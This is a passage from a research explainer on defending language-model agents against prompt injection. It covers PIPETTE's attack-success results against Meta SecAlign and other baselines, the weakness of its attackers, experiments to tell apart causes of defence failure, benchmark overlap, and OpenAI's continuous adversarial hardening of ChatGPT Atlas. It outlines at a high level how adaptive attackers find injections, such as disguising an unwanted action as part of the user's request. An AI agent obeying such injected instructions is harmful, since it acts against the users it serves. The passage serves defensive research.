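| Llama 3.1 8B | None against injection | 7.5% | 17.5% |
| | Meta SecAlign | 2.5% | 12.5% |
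| | PIPETTE | 0% | 2.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | None against injection | 40.0% | 70.0% |
| | SecOPD | 15.0% | 30.0% |
| | PIPETTE | 2.5% | 5.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Instruction hierarchy | 50.0% | 92.5% |
| | Instruction hierarchy and PIPETTE | 5.0% | 10.0% |

With PIPETTE, attacks succeeded 0% to 10% of the time, and benign utility stayed within about a point of the original agents'. On GPT-OSS-20B, broken cases fell from 37 to 4, a drop far too large to be due to chance.

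But the attackers were weak. Both searches used a 4-billion-parameter model to write the attacks, and the genetic search succeeded against Meta SecAlign in only 12.5% of cases. Nasr and colleagues' genetic search reached 96% against Meta SecAlign on a larger model. The difference in models accounts for some of that gap, but a search that breaks the unprotected Llama in only 7 of 40 cases is a weak test of a defence added to it. The searches could react to the agent's behaviour, but their instructions contained nothing about PIPETTE. An attacker who knew about the two written checks might try to pass them, for example by making the unwanted action look like a step in the user's request.

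### Telling the causes apart

A trained model can fail against new attacks for at least four reasons:

- It has overfitted to the wording of the training attacks.
- The training attacks covered too few strategies.
- The benchmark overlapped with the training data, so the earlier score was too good.
- The attacker searched for weaknesses in the trained model itself.

More than one can be true at once, but they call for different remedies. Rewording the old attacks might fix the first and would do nothing about the second. Better test data would expose an inflated score without making the model any safer. Each cause also predicts a different result if researchers vary one thing at a time:

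| Possible cause | Experiment | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Overfitting to wording | Reword the training attacks without changing the strategy | Attacks that the model had learned to resist work again |
| Too few strategies | Train on equal numbers of attacks, on the same tasks, from a few strategies or from many, then test with a strategy left out of both | The model trained on many strategies resists better |
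| Overlap with the benchmark | Test on tasks and attacks written after the training, and equally hard for an untrained model | The trained model does much worse than on the old benchmark |
| Attacker's response | Replay attacks found on the untrained model, then run the same search afresh on the trained one | The replayed attacks fail and the new search succeeds |

The published results don't separate these causes cleanly. When the attack success rate against Meta SecAlign rose from 2% to 96%, the wording, the strategies, the number of attempts and the feedback to the attacker all changed together. Han and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of an attacker adapting to the model. They trained an attacker against Qwen3-4B, and it found weaknesses that the fixed jailbreaks had missed. But it could have succeeded by using new wording or new strategies, so we can't tell from this result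 what the training had failed to cover.

PIPETTE's coverage scores are the most direct evidence about strategies. A cleaner test would train on equal samples from the three collections, matched by task. He and colleagues already have the data for it.

Overlap between training and test data is easy to underestimate. Many recent models have probably trained on AgentDojo's standard attack, and the training and test tasks can overlap too. PIPETTE trains on AgentDyn and tests on AgentDojo. This keeps the individual tasks separate, but AgentDyn extends AgentDojo. Both include tools for email, calendars, banking and files, and some attackers' goals are similar, such as sending money to an outside account. PIPETTE also used some of AgentDojo's weaker attacks in its warm-up training, then left them out of the test. An agent at a company with unfamiliar tools would be a harder test, though the overlap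 doesn't invalidate the result.

### Attacks generated inside the training loop

Image recognition offers the best evidence that adversarial training can work. An attacker there changes the pixels of a picture slightly so that a model misclassifies it. As Nasr and colleagues recount, training on a fixed set of altered pictures failed quickly against adaptive attackers, just as it has with language models. Training gave meaningful robustness only when the program searched for a new worst-case alteration at every step, against the model as it stood at that moment:

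$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the model's error and $\delta$ the alteration. The inner part finds the alteration that increases the error most, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. $S$ is the set of allowed alterations, for example those that change no pixel by more than a small amount. The robustness extends only to attacks in $S$, so an attacker who rotates the picture instead may still succeed.

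A useful $S$ is hard to define for text. Changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, while a completely rewritten injection can carry the same instruction. The inner search is also slower, and no known method for text finds near-worst cases as reliably as the best image attacks do. A training loop for language models can therefore cover only the attacks its attacker model can find.

PIPETTE's attacker practises only against the original agent, whose weights stay fixed, and the agent trains afterwards in a single pass. The training data therefore misses any weaknesses that appear only after training. The obvious next step would be a second round against the trained agent, but that agent may resist so well that a new attacker model would have too few successes to learn from. He and colleagues leave a second round to future work.

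Developers repeatedly look for new attacks and train their models on them. OpenAI does this for the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas, as it describes in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). An attacker model trained with reinforcement learning looks for injections that work on the agent, and OpenAI uses those injections to train the agent's next version. He and colleagues say that pairing automated attacks with adversarial training in this way is common practice in industry, and also cite work by Google, Meta and Microsoft.

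A repeated cycle avoids one weakness of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke, which was that they stayed the same while the attackers adapted. If OpenAI finds a new kind of injection before criminals do, it can train against it before anyone is harmed. If criminals find it first, the cycle could still help, because the attack would stop working after the next update. The protection depends on whether OpenAI's attacker model finds the same weaknesses that outsiders would, and on how long each update takes.

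OpenAI doesn't expect the cycle to end, and says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.
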